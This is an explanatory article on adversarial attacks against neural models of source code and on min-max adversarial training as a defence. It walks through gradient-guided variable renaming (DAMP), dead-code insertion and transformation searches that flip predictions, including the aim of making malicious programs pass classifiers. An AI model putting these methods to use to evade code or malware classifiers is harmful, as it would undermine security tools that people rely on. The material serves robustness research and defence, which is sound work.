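# Min-max adversarial training for models of source code

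## Background: code models, adversarial examples and the min-max objective

A code model is a neural network that makes predictions about source code or writes it. Programmers use such models in tools that complete lines, suggest names or flag likely bugs. Renaming a variable or adding a statement that does nothing can change a model's prediction, even though the program runs exactly as before. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to cause such an error. Min-max adversarial training is a way to make a model less prone to these errors. For each program in the training data, the method searches for the permitted edit that most increases the model's error, trains the model on the edited program, then repeats the search against the updated model. The method comes from work on image classifiers, and researchers began to apply it to code around 2020.

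Code models vary widely in size. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers that test code models with behaviour-preserving edits, and sorts the models into three families. The first is small networks that learn one task directly from code, such as code2vec and code2seq. The second is pre-trained models such as CodeBERT, which first learn from large collections of code and are then fine-tuned, or trained further on a particular task. The third is general-purpose large language models such as GPT-4. The early experiments with min-max training for code used small networks.

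### Tasks, inputs and scores

Three tasks recur in this research. In method-name prediction, the model receives the body of a method (a named block of code that does one job) and predicts the method's name. Alon, Levy and colleagues (2018) consider this a good benchmark in *code2seq* because method names in open-source Java projects tend to be short and precise, and a method body is often a complete unit of logic.

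Type inference is the task of determining the type of a variable or expression, such as number, string or Boolean, in languages where programmers need not declare it. Bielik and Vechev (2020) studied it for JavaScript and TypeScript in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*. One program requires many predictions; a short function in their paper requires twelve.

A clone detection model takes two pieces of code and predicts whether they do the same thing. The usual benchmark, BigCloneBench, contains more than six million true clone pairs from Java projects (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022, *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*). Clone detection and method-name prediction were the most common tasks in the review by Asgari and colleagues, each accounting for 29% of the literature.

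The network receives a program as a series of tokens, which are the names, numbers and symbols in its text. Many models split names further into subtokens, so that `ArrayList` becomes `Array` and `List`. The vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens that a model can represent. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020) used an input vocabulary of 15,000 entries in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*. A one-hot vector represents a single token and is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at that token's place and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying it by a table of learned numbers selects one row, the token's embedding, which the rest of the network uses in its computations. Ordinary software looks up the row by its index instead of multiplying. As Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) explain in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, the one-hot form is useful in attacks because an attacker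 can compute how the loss responds to a one-hot vector but cannot usefully do so for an index.

Programs also have a structure that a flat series of tokens hides. A parser turns a program into an abstract syntax tree (AST), whose leaves hold names and constants and whose inner nodes stand for constructs such as loops and declarations. Two models common in this research, seq2seq and code2seq, differ in whether they use this structure. Seq2seq takes in the subtokens in order, while code2seq takes in a random sample of AST paths from one leaf to another, 200 per method in the final version. Alon and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two Java methods that count how often a character occurs in a string, one with a `do-while` loop and one with a `for` loop. The methods look quite different as text, but they have AST paths that differ in only one node.

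Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Each step uses a small group of examples called a batch. One pass through all the training data is called an epoch.

The standard score for predicted names is F1. Precision is the share of predicted subtokens that belong to the true name, recall is the share of the true name's subtokens that the model produced, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). If the true name is `indexOfTarget` and the model predicts `indexOf`, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8, or 80 on the 0-to-100 scale that most papers use. Clean F1 is the score on unmodified programs, and adversarial F1 is the score on the same programs after an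 attack. *CLAWSAT* (Jia, Srikant and colleagues, 2022) reports these as GEN-F1 and ROB-F1. For yes-or-no tasks, researchers often report the attack success rate, which is the share of previously correct predictions that an attack turns wrong. For type prediction, Bielik and Vechev use a demanding measure they call robustness, which is the share of positions at which no valid edit produces a wrong prediction. Nobody can try every edit, so they estimate robustness with an attack of up to 1,300 iterations.

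### Harmless edits, wrong answers

Ramakrishnan and colleagues open with a Java method whose name code2seq correctly predicts as `indexOfTarget`. When they add a few logging statements, which print messages but don't otherwise change what the method does, the prediction becomes `search`. A human might accept that answer, since finding an index is a kind of search, but it shares no subtokens with the correct name, so the F1 score for this method drops from 100 to 0.

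The code2vec model, a predecessor of code2seq, labels a sorting method `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. When Yefet and colleagues renamed the method's variable `array` to `ttypes`, the model predicted `contains` with a probability of 99.97%, so its confidence did not reveal the error. When Bielik and Vechev renamed a parameter from `hex` to `color`, their type inference model classed the parameter, a string, as a number and also got the type of a nearby function call wrong. Its probabilities for predictions that stayed correct also fell, in one case from 1.0 to 0.4. By renaming only local variables, Yang and colleagues overturned 27.79% of the correct verdicts of a CodeBERT clone detector that had scored about 97% accuracy on ordinary test pairs.

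Robustness in code models is partly a convenience. A developer exploring an unfamiliar code base would like similar pieces of code to get similar descriptions, and a type predictor runs again every time the user edits the file, so its predictions should be stable. Robustness also matters for security. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of malware classifiers, where a small modification should not make a malicious program pass as safe.

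What an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, they have the model's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, they can only submit inputs and see the outputs, typically labels and confidence scores. Yang and colleagues regard white-box attacks as less practical because companies usually run their models on remote servers. Yefet and colleagues still think the white-box assumption is reasonable, because an attacker can query the remote model, train an imitation on its answers, attack the imitation and use the resulting inputs against the original. The dispute hardly matters for training, since whoever trains a model has its weights and can use the stronger white-box search. Min-max training normally defends against non-targeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, rather than targeted attacks, which aim for a particular one.

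### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed making the average *worst-case* loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[W(\theta,x,y)\bigr], \qquad W(\theta,x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

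Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input with correct label y, 𝒟 for the distribution that the examples come from, L for the loss, 𝒮 for the set of permitted changes δ, and W for the worst loss that a permitted change can cause. The inner maximisation holds the weights fixed and looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most, which is the problem of attacking the model. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that worst-case loss. Objectives of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. They are attractive because they define success in advance. If the worst-case loss on an example is close to zero, no change in 𝒮 can fool the model on that example, whatever method an attacker uses to look for one. This guarantee covers only the changes in 𝒮, and it holds only to the extent that the search finds the worst of them.

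For images, the search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Take a photograph from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour images, and suppose that an attacker may alter each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The permitted images form a small "ball" around the original. PGD starts at a random point in this ball. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed, and moves every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. If a value has now strayed more than 8 from the original, PGD projects it back to the nearest permitted value. Then it takes another step. In symbols,

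$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where α is the step size, sgn keeps only the sign of the gradient, and Π is the projection. After seven steps, training updates the weights on the altered image, still with its correct label. The next batch faces a new search against the new weights.

There were two reasons to doubt that this would work. First, PGD might get stuck at a poor local maximum and miss far worse changes. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. Second, a weight update that lowers the loss at one altered image might not lower the worst-case loss over the whole ball. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, guarantees that it does if the loss is smooth and the search finds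 the exact maximum. Neither condition strictly holds for neural networks of this kind, but the worst-case loss fell steadily in the experiments.

Training with a weaker search, which took one large step instead of several small ones, taught the network to handle single-step examples but gave it no resistance to PGD. With the full method, a model for handwritten digits kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack tested. The CIFAR10 model kept 45.8%, compared with 87.3% on unaltered images. These figures date from 2017 and are now of historical interest, but researchers working on code adopted the method.

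### What changes when the input is a program

Ramakrishnan and colleagues wrote the objective for code as

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}^{k}} L(w,\, q(x),\, y)\right]$$

with w for the weights. In place of a small δ added to the pixels there is q, a sequence of k program transformations together with any new names or strings that they need. An attacker who may choose any such sequence is a k-adversary. Bielik and Vechev set out a very similar objective in the same year. On paper little has changed. In practice neither the step nor the projection of PGD survives.

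The step fails because programs are discrete. A pixel value can go from 100 to 102, but there is no name partway between `array` and `ttypes`. An attacker can still compute a gradient for the one-hot vector of `array` and move along it, but the result is a blend of the whole vocabulary, which the attacker must then convert back into a single real name.

The projection fails for code because the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it changes the program's behaviour. For images, a small ball is a reasonable approximation of the changes that should not matter, since changing a pixel slightly leaves a cat looking like a cat. In code, replacing `<` with `<=` alters one character and may break a loop, while renaming a variable throughout a file alters dozens of places and breaks nothing. The attacker also can't rely on changes too small to notice because, as Yefet and colleagues observe,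 every change in code is perceptible. Researchers therefore define the permitted set by listing transformations that should preserve behaviour, and the adversary chooses from that list.

A single edit to code can also affect many parts of a program, as when renaming a variable changes every place where it occurs. In type inference, one edit can disturb the predictions for many positions at once, because most models process the entire program. Bielik and Vechev consider a discrete edit much more disruptive than a slight change to a pixel, and they attribute their modest gains from adversarial training alone to this. Ramakrishnan and colleagues similarly conjecture that code2seq benefited less from adversarial training than seq2seq did because one transformation may alter several of the AST paths that code2seq relies on.

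### Three procedures called "adversarial training"

Terminology in this field is loose. Asgari and colleagues found much the same kind of test called adversarial attacks, counterfactual examples and obfuscation. Papers also use "adversarial training", or close variants of the term, for procedures that differ in whether and how often they search for a bad edit.

Data augmentation adds randomly transformed copies of programs to the training data, without searching for copies that the model handles poorly. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used it as a baseline, pairing each program with one random variant and summing the two losses.

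Fixed-set retraining searches for adversarial examples only once, before retraining begins. Yang and colleagues, who call their version adversarial fine-tuning, attacked a trained model on its own training programs. For each program they kept one altered version, either the first that fooled the model or, if none did, the one that most reduced its confidence in the correct answer. They added these to the training data and fine-tuned the model again. The examples were the worst the attack could find for the original weights, but they may not remain the worst once fine-tuning changes those weights.

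Min-max adversarial training repeats the search for adversarial examples as the weights change. The method Yefet and colleagues call "adversarial training" does this with a search that takes little compute. It perturbs each example with a single attack step during training and minimises the ordinary and adversarial losses together. They use "adversarial fine-tuning" for a different method, which makes one pass over adversarial versions of the training examples after normal training has finished.

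The label matters most for interpreting results. After retraining, the CodeBERT models of Yang and colleagues classified 87.59% of the earlier adversarial examples correctly, averaged over three tasks. The original models had scored zero because the set consisted only of inputs that had fooled them. This is a real improvement on old attacks, but the test did not include a new attack on the retrained weights. Ramakrishnan and colleagues computed their adversarial F1 scores by attacking each trained model afresh, which is a harder test.

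## Which program changes the adversary may make

The min-max objective for code does not specify which edits belong in the permitted set, 𝒬ᵏ. If the set is too narrow, attacks that the designers left out may still work. If it is too broad, an edit may change the program's correct label, and the model then trains on the wrong one.

### Transformations, parameters and sketches

Ramakrishnan and colleagues define a transformation as a function t: ℛ × 𝒳 → 𝒳, where 𝒳 is the set of programs and ℛ a set of parameters. A transformation that renames a variable needs the new name as its parameter. One that turns `x > 0` into `0 < x` needs none. The designer fixes a collection 𝒯 of transformations, and the adversary chooses k of them in order, repeats included, with a parameter for each:

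$$q(x) = t_k\bigl(r_k,\, \ldots\, t_2(r_2,\, t_1(r_1, x))\bigr), \qquad t_i\in\mathcal{T},\; r_i\in\mathcal{R}$$

𝒬ᵏ contains every such q. If each transformation preserves behaviour, so does any sequence of them, because equivalence is transitive, as *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) explains. The argument works only if every step preserves behaviour exactly. If a transformation is slightly wrong, the program's behaviour is more likely to change as k grows.

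Ramakrishnan and colleagues split the adversary's choice into two steps. The adversary first chooses a sequence of transformations without their parameters, which produces a sketch, a program with holes that has the structure of the new program. It then chooses the words that fill the holes. For example, renaming both variables in `if (x > 0) y = false;` gives the sketch `if (HOLE1 > 0) HOLE2 = false;`. The two holes must receive different names, or the edit would merge the two variables.

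With eight transformations, there are eight sequences of length 1 and 8⁵ = 32,768 of length 5. In the main experiments, a single transformation leaves at most one hole, which can be filled with any of the 15,000 vocabulary entries. Seven of the transformations leave a hole and one does not, so a single transformation can produce up to 7 × 15,000 + 1 = 105,001 finished programs from each original.

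The formal set 𝒬¹ is larger than the set that the software of Ramakrishnan and colleagues searches. A method with five local variables has five sites (places where an edit can apply) for renaming, and 𝒬¹ as defined could include all five. Their software picks one variable at random when it builds the sketch, so the adversary controls only the new name. An attacker who could also choose the site might do more damage.

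### The eight transformations and what each one costs

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested each transformation separately on normally trained models, using a Java dataset published with code2seq. On unmodified methods, seq2seq had an F1 of 37.8 and code2seq had 41.4. The table shows how many F1 points each model lost, first with a random word in the hole and then with a word chosen by gradient to raise the loss. The Java code is illustrative.

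| Transformation | Result | seq2seq: random / chosen | code2seq: random / chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add dead code | `if (false) { int HOLE = 0; }` at the start or end | 4.0 / 7.7 | 1.4 / 2.9 |
| Insert a print statement | `System.out.println("HOLE");` at the start or end | 2.7 / 6.1 | 3.8 / 10.2 |
| Wrap in try/catch | `try { … } catch (Exception HOLE) { throw HOLE; }` | 2.5 / 9.4 | 1.4 / 7.8 |
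| Rename a field | `this.count` → `this.HOLE` | 2.3 / 5.4 | 2.0 / 2.0 |
| Rename a parameter | `int sum(int[] a)` → `int sum(int[] HOLE)` | 0.3 / 3.0 | 0.3 / 4.7 |
| Rename a local variable | `int total = 0;` → `int HOLE = 0;` | 0.3 / 2.2 | 0.0 / 2.5 |
| Rewrite a Boolean | `true` → `("HOLE" == "HOLE")` | 0.0 / 0.7 | 0.2 / 0.5 |
| Unroll a loop by one step | `while (c) { s; }` → `if (c) { s; while (c) { s; } }` | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.4 |

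The choice of word often matters more than the change in structure. Wrapping a method in try/catch changes its syntax tree in the same way whatever the exception variable is called, but a well-chosen name increases the drop in seq2seq's score from 2.5 points to 9.4. Renaming a parameter at random barely affects either model, while a well-chosen name lowers code2seq's score by 4.7 points. For field renaming in code2seq, however, a well-chosen name did no better than a random one.

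The three transformations that add code lower model performance the most overall, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues attribute to the new tokens they introduce. Part of the gap may also arise because some transformations apply to fewer methods. Any method can take an extra print statement, but only a method with a `while` loop can have one unrolled, and methods without one pull the average drop towards zero. Loop unrolling alone had no effect on seq2seq, but it strengthened other attacks when combined with them.

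The small figures for renaming don't mean that names are a minor weakness, because the adversary here renames only one variable, at a site it did not choose. The attack of Yang and colleagues can rename every local variable in turn, and it made a clone detector fail on more than a quarter of the cases it had classified correctly. When the adversary of Ramakrishnan and colleagues can use whichever of the eight transformations hurts most, seq2seq loses 14.5 points, about 1.5 times its loss from the worst single transformation.

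The eight are a small fraction of the transformations researchers have tried. Asgari and colleagues counted 121 in the 45 papers they examined. Renaming appears in 86.5% of the papers, dead code in 64.5%, and changes to control flow, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, in 58%. Only 6% replace one library call with an equivalent one, although programmers do this routinely.

### Edits that keep the label but change the behaviour

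For some tasks, preserving behaviour is stricter than necessary. Changing a variable's value from 2 to 7 may change what the program computes, but the variable is still a number. Bielik and Vechev call an edit label-preserving if the correct prediction stays the same, and semantics-preserving if the program's behaviour also stays the same. By their definitions, every semantics-preserving edit is therefore label-preserving.

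Their adversary for type inference may replace one number with another, `"get"` with `"load"`, or `true` with `false`. It may add a parameter to a function or an extra argument to a call, turning `inc(x)` into `inc(x, y + 1)`. They also permit edits meant to preserve behaviour, including renaming, adding unused expressions, and adding a conditional whose two branches are identical. One of these edits replaces an expression `e` with `[e, e][0]`. This changes behaviour when evaluating `e` twice matters, as when `e` increments a counter, but the edit is still acceptable for type inference because the type stays the same.

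Also allowing edits that change a program's behavior but preserve its label gives the adversary more options and makes the model's task harder, but these edits must be defined separately for each task. Changing `x % 2 == 0` to `x % 7 == 0` doesn't affect any types, so the labels for type prediction stay correct. In method-name prediction, the same edit would make the label `isEven` wrong. In vulnerability detection, changing the size of a buffer could create the flaw that the model is meant to find. Semantics-preserving edits are easier to reuse across tasks because many labels depend on what a program does.

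Some useful edits fall between the two kinds. *COSET* (2019), a benchmark for code models, has a separate category for "semantics-approximating" transformations, such as replacing a call to a sorting function with one to a version that also takes a comparison rule. Its third category covers edits that change behaviour outright, such as removing error handling. An adversary could in principle also use edits that change the label, if something computes the new correct answer each time. Bielik and Vechev point out that this usually means running the program or a static analyser (a tool that works out properties of code without executing it), which takes a lot of computation.

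### Do the edits really preserve behaviour?

Several of the eight transformations preserve semantics only under a loose definition. Adding a print statement, for example, changes the program's output. Asgari and colleagues define dead code as code that never runs, but they count print statements as dead code because they consider the output irrelevant to the program's logic. That is reasonable for many programs, but not for one whose output another program reads.

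Renaming a field is risky because the datasets consist of single methods, while a field belongs to the whole class. If `this.count` becomes `this.total` in one method only, that method may refer to a field that doesn't exist. Renaming a parameter is safer, though in Python it breaks any caller that passes the argument by name. Adding dead code can also break a program. For example, the Java compiler rejects a statement placed directly after a `return` because it is unreachable.

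Try/catch blocks also need care. *Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2020) acknowledges that one of its transformations preserves normal execution but changes how the program handles errors. Ramakrishnan and colleagues limit this risk by having the `catch` block rethrow the exception.

Yang and colleagues set stricter limits. They rename only local variables that the code defines and initialises, and they use only new names that do not already appear in the code. A new name therefore cannot already belong to another variable, which the distinct-holes rule alone does not guarantee.

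Other researchers have compiled and run the transformed code. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) describes a check for complete programs: compile the original and the transformed version with the same settings, run both on the same inputs, and compare the exit status, the printed output and any files written. An added print statement would fail this check. The same work explains how a textbook rewrite can go wrong. Take this loop, which adds up the non-negative entries of an array:

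```java
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    sum += a[i];
}
```

Converting the `for` loop to a `while` loop by moving `i++` to the end of the body breaks the program. At the first negative entry, `continue` jumps straight to the condition and skips `i++`, so the program loops forever. A correct transformation must run the update before every such jump or leave the loop unchanged.

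Such mistakes are common. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 28 publications that used a total of 94 different transformations. They took 39 from four publications that shared code for C or C++, applied them to functions from a standard vulnerability dataset and inspected up to 20 results for each. For 23 of the 39, at least one result changed what the code did. This figure doesn't show how often each transformation fails, and some of the tools may have worked better on the programs they were written for. The eight transformations of Ramakrishnan and colleagues were not among the 39, because they handle only Java and Python.

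Code models are fragile even when the edits are valid. When Hort and colleagues applied the 16 transformations that had passed inspection, the predictions of two vulnerability detectors changed in 49% of cases.

Careful engineering can do much better. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* reports a test of 14 transformations on three Python projects: SymPy (symbolic mathematics), sqlfluff (checking database queries) and xarray (labelled arrays). The procedure applied each transformation at every possible site and then ran the project's full test suite. None of the almost 43,000 tests changed its outcome. Tests can miss a difference in behaviour, but this is far stronger evidence than reading 20 examples. However, this method requires a whole project that can be run, and method-name datasets usually offer only fragments, for which a syntax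 check may be the best available check.

The check can also be part of the attack. *Auto-SPT* (2025) searches for the most damaging combination of transformations and requires an equivalence checker to accept the result, so the checker in effect defines the permitted set. No checker can settle equivalence for all programs, so it will either accept some edits that change a program's behavior or reject some that preserve it.

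How much an invalid edit matters depends on the model's input. A model that predicts method names receives only the method, so renaming a field only there produces the same input as renaming it throughout the class. The attack is therefore still feasible with a little more work. An edit that makes a loop run forever can't be justified this way. Permitting it makes the model look more fragile than it is, since no attacker wants a broken program, and may give the training example a false label.

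### Should the edits look natural?

A valid edit can still look absurd. Yang and colleagues give the example of a C function with a variable called `buffer`. MHM, an earlier attack that picks replacement names at random from a fixed list, fooled the model by renaming the variable `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Their own attack, ALERT, fooled the same model with `queue`. They argue that an adversarial example should preserve both what the code does when it runs and what it means to programmers, who rely on names to understand it.

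ALERT enforces this by shrinking the list of candidate names. It hides each occurrence of a variable and uses a pre-trained model to predict words that fit the context. It generates 60 candidates, compares their embeddings with that of the original name and keeps the 30 most similar, so the adversary chooses from a few dozen names per variable instead of a vocabulary of thousands. Four experienced programmers rated 100 examples from each attack on a scale from 1 to 5. ALERT's names averaged close to 4, and MHM's about 2.

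Du, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, found the same pattern across five attacks, with random renaming producing the lowest-quality examples and context-based renaming the highest. Attacks with high success rates often produced unnatural code. This trade-off is expected, since an adversary with fewer options tends to find a milder worst case.

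The objection also applies to edits other than renaming. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies models that fix bugs. Ten developers judged more than a thousand programs transformed with 18 kinds of edit from the literature, and considered 58.8% of them natural and 19.3% unnatural. Only 52.4% of the inputs that exposed a lack of robustness came from natural edits. Le-Cong and colleagues conclude that tests with unnatural code can lead researchers to work on failures that hardly ever occur in practice. Natural edits alone still changed the outcome for between 8.8% and 29.4% of the bugs, depending on the repair tool.

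There is a good reply on behalf of the larger set. If 𝒩 is the natural part of 𝒬ᵏ, then

$$\max_{q\in\mathcal{N}} L(w, q(x), y) \;\le\; \max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}^k} L(w, q(x), y)$$

A model with a low worst-case loss on the whole set therefore also has a low worst-case loss on the natural edits. Nobody has to decide which edits count as natural, which would be difficult. Three of the four senior developers whom Le-Cong and colleagues interviewed were unsure what "natural" meant when applied to code, and an automatic measure that the team built with large language models reached only 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Some attackers also don't need their edits to look natural, since the author of a malicious program doesn't submit it for code review and can give its variables any names.

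The inequality holds, but it helps only if training achieves a low loss on the larger set, which can require the model to ignore useful information. A model that gives the same answer however an attacker renames all the variables in a program cannot use those names at all, though human readers find them very useful. If the adversary may rename only one variable, the model can still use the other names. If the adversary must choose natural names, the model can still rely on roughly what a name means, because `queue` still hints at what `buffer` was for.

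The right set of allowed changes depends on the threat. There is a strong case for letting the adversary use any valid name when the model is a malware classifier. Natural edits are more representative of the code seen by a tool that suggests names or types to cooperative programmers. Bielik and Vechev, who train against the worst case, suggest that future work could focus on the changes developers commonly make, especially where a model cannot be robust to every change.

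## Searching for the change that raises the loss most

To solve the inner maximisation exactly, an attacker would have to run the model on every program in the permitted set. If the attacker may rename three variables in a method using a vocabulary of 15,000 words, there are 15,000³, or about 3.4 trillion, ways to fill the three holes left for the names. Testing them all at 10,000 candidates a second would take more than ten years for just one method out of hundreds of thousands. Structural changes multiply the count. Eight transformations give 32,768 sequences of length five, and a sequence that leaves five holes can be filled in about 7.6 × 10²⁰ ways.

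In its general form, the problem is also PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time. Few computer scientists expect such a problem to have an efficient algorithm.

The proof uses program transformations to imitate a computer. The contents of the computer's memory are stored in a string that the program never uses, so changing the string doesn't affect the program's behaviour. For each rule by which the computer updates its memory, there is a transformation that rewrites the matching piece of the string. The model is chosen so that its loss is high only when the string shows that the computation has ended in "yes". The adversary can then raise the loss exactly when the answer is "yes", so a method that always found the worst sequence of transformations would also solve every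 problem in PSPACE.

This argument depends on sequences long enough to follow a whole computation, which may take exponentially many steps. When k is 1, each original has at most 105,001 variants, so an exact search is feasible for one method but not for an entire training set in every epoch. Practical attacks therefore look for a change that raises the loss, without a guarantee that it raises it the most. The loss they reach is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is.

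### Following the gradient to a new name

The attack that Yefet and colleagues designed, called DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs), uses the gradient to pick a name. The attacker chooses one variable, holds the model's weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the variable's one-hot vector v̄. A non-targeted attack moves in the direction that raises the loss on the correct label y:

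$$v' = \bar v + \eta\,\nabla_{\bar v} L(\theta, x, y)$$

A targeted attack moves the opposite way on the label that the attacker wants, $y_{\text{bad}}$, so as to make that label more likely:

$$v' = \bar v - \eta\,\nabla_{\bar v} L(\theta, x, y_{\text{bad}})$$

Here η is the step size. The result v′ is a blend of many words, so DAMP uses the word with the largest entry as the new name.

The gradient g has one entry for each word in the vocabulary. If the variable is now called a, the loss after renaming it to b is roughly

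$$L(b) \approx L(a) + g_b - g_a$$

One gradient computation gives an estimate for every word. The entry g_b is the dot product of word b's embedding with the gradient of the loss with respect to the variable's embedding. When a variable occurs in several places, g_b is the sum of the contributions from each place.

Because the estimate can be wrong, DAMP tests its candidates by running the model on them. It can try the few highest-scoring names instead of one, then repeat the step from each. Yefet and colleagues call the number of names tried at each step the width of the search and the number of steps its depth. Against code2vec they used a width and depth of 2, which allows at most six names per program.

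Renaming a single variable this way changed 94% of code2vec's correct predictions. Adding one unused variable declaration with a well-chosen name changed 78%. Yefet and colleagues suggest that renaming works better because it alters every occurrence of the variable, while the unused declaration affects only one place in the code.

They also attacked two graph neural networks, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, which represent a program as linked nodes. The task was to fill a blank in C# code with the right variable from a list of two to five candidates. DAMP succeeded in 42% of cases against GGNN and 16% against GNN-FiLM, even with a depth of 10 for the latter. Both models process names character by character, so the attack could use any string as a new name. In one example, renaming a variable from `destination` to `scsqbhj` made GGNN fill a blank in a *different* method with the wrong field. The program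 still compiled but now had a bug. The gap between code2vec and the graph networks is hard to interpret because the models differ in size, depth and task. Code2vec has to choose from about 200,000 method names, so it has many more possible wrong answers.

Targeted attacks were harder. Across ten randomly chosen target names, the success rate of renaming variables ranged from 17% for `clear` to 90% for `mergeFrom`. For four of the ten, a simple counting rule did better than DAMP, which uses gradients. The rule picks the variable name that occurs most exclusively in methods with the target label in the training data.

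Occasionally a single edit fools a model on many programs. Adding `int introsorter = 0;` made code2vec predict `sort` with 100% confidence for several unrelated methods. But most adversarial examples did not carry over from one program to another, so a trainer has to search separately for each program in the dataset.

### Defences against DAMP

Yefet and colleagues tested several defences on code2vec. The table gives the main results, including the success rate of non-targeted attacks. The test set contained only methods that the original model had named correctly, so that model's clean F1 is 100 by construction.

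| Defence | Clean F1 | Success of renaming | Success of dead code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 94.0% | 77.2% |
| Hide all variable names at test time | 80.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Hide them in training as well | 90.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Hide only the name that fits least | 97.9 | 25.7% | 3.3% |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 31.2% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.1 | 86.4% | 68.9% |
| Limit the vocabulary to 10,000 names | 92.7 | 93.4% | 68.9% |

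Adversarial training, with its repeated one-step search, almost eliminated the dead-code attack and cut the success of the renaming attack by two thirds, but lowered F1 by five points. The single pass of adversarial fine-tuning did little against either attack and reduced accuracy more. It even raised the share of methods for which a targeted dead-code attack could make the model predict `run`, from 22% to 43%.

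The outlier defence seems to offer the best trade-off. It measures how far each variable's embedding is from the average embedding of the other names and constants in the method, and hides the most distant variable if that distance exceeds a threshold. However, the attacker in this experiment had access only to the model, not the defence. An attacker who knew about the filter could search only for names that pass it, so the 25.7% is probably optimistic. An adversarially trained model has no separate filter to evade.

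Training without variable names is also a strong alternative to adversarial training. It stops these two attacks completely, and its F1 score is only 4.6 points lower than that of adversarial training, which still lets nearly a third of renaming attacks succeed. But it protects only against edits to the names it removes, so an attacker can still put a misleading word in a printed message or a field name.

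### Algorithm 1: trying every transformation

DAMP starts from one kind of edit and looks for a good name. Ramakrishnan and colleagues wanted an adversary that could also choose between kinds of edit, and their Algorithm 1 adds a loop for this purpose. In outline, for a program x with label y and current weights w:

```text
1  for each sequence t of k transformations:
2      s  = the sketch that t produces from x
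3      g  = gradient of the loss at the holes of s
4      x' = s with each hole filled by the word that g favours
5      if loss(w, x', y) is the highest so far, keep x'
6  return the program kept
```

Line 1 searches for the structure by brute force. It can try all eight sequences when k = 1, but only a random sample when k = 5. Line 2 builds the sketch, which also determines the sites.

Lines 3 and 4 fill the holes with one gradient step, much as DAMP does with a width and depth of 1. If the sketch has several holes, the search uses the same gradient for all of them and chooses each word without considering the others, so it usually misses pairs of words that raise the loss only in combination. Line 5 runs the model on the finished program and compares its actual loss with the highest so far. This rules out a sketch whose filling turned out to be harmless if another sketch does better,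 but it can't correct a bad choice within a sketch, because each sketch gets only one filling.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can go wrong. Suppose the vocabulary has four words, the hole currently holds `total`, and the loss is 0.5.

| Word | Gradient entry | Estimated loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total` | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| `index` | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| `get` | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
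| `file` | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

The estimate for `get` is 0.5 + 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.7, the highest of the four, so line 4 fills the hole with `get`. The actual loss with `get` is only 0.9. The search never tests the worst word, `file`, which has a loss of 2.3.

The estimate fails because the gradient describes the loss only close to `total`, while a change of name is a jump all the way to another word. Imagine sliding gradually from `total` to the new word, with s as the share of the new word in the blend. The figures in the table would fit these two curves:

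$$L_{\texttt{get}}(s) = 0.5 + 1.2s - 0.8s^2, \qquad L_{\texttt{file}}(s) = 0.5 + 0.9s + 0.9s^2$$

The loss rises faster at first toward `get`, but that curve soon flattens, while the curve toward `file` keeps getting steeper. The gradient gives only the starting slopes, 1.2 for `get` and 0.9 for `file`, and leaves out the squared terms. This is less of a problem for PGD on images because its steps are small. For code, the simplest fix is to test more than one candidate. A search with a width of 2 would have tested `file` as well as `get`.

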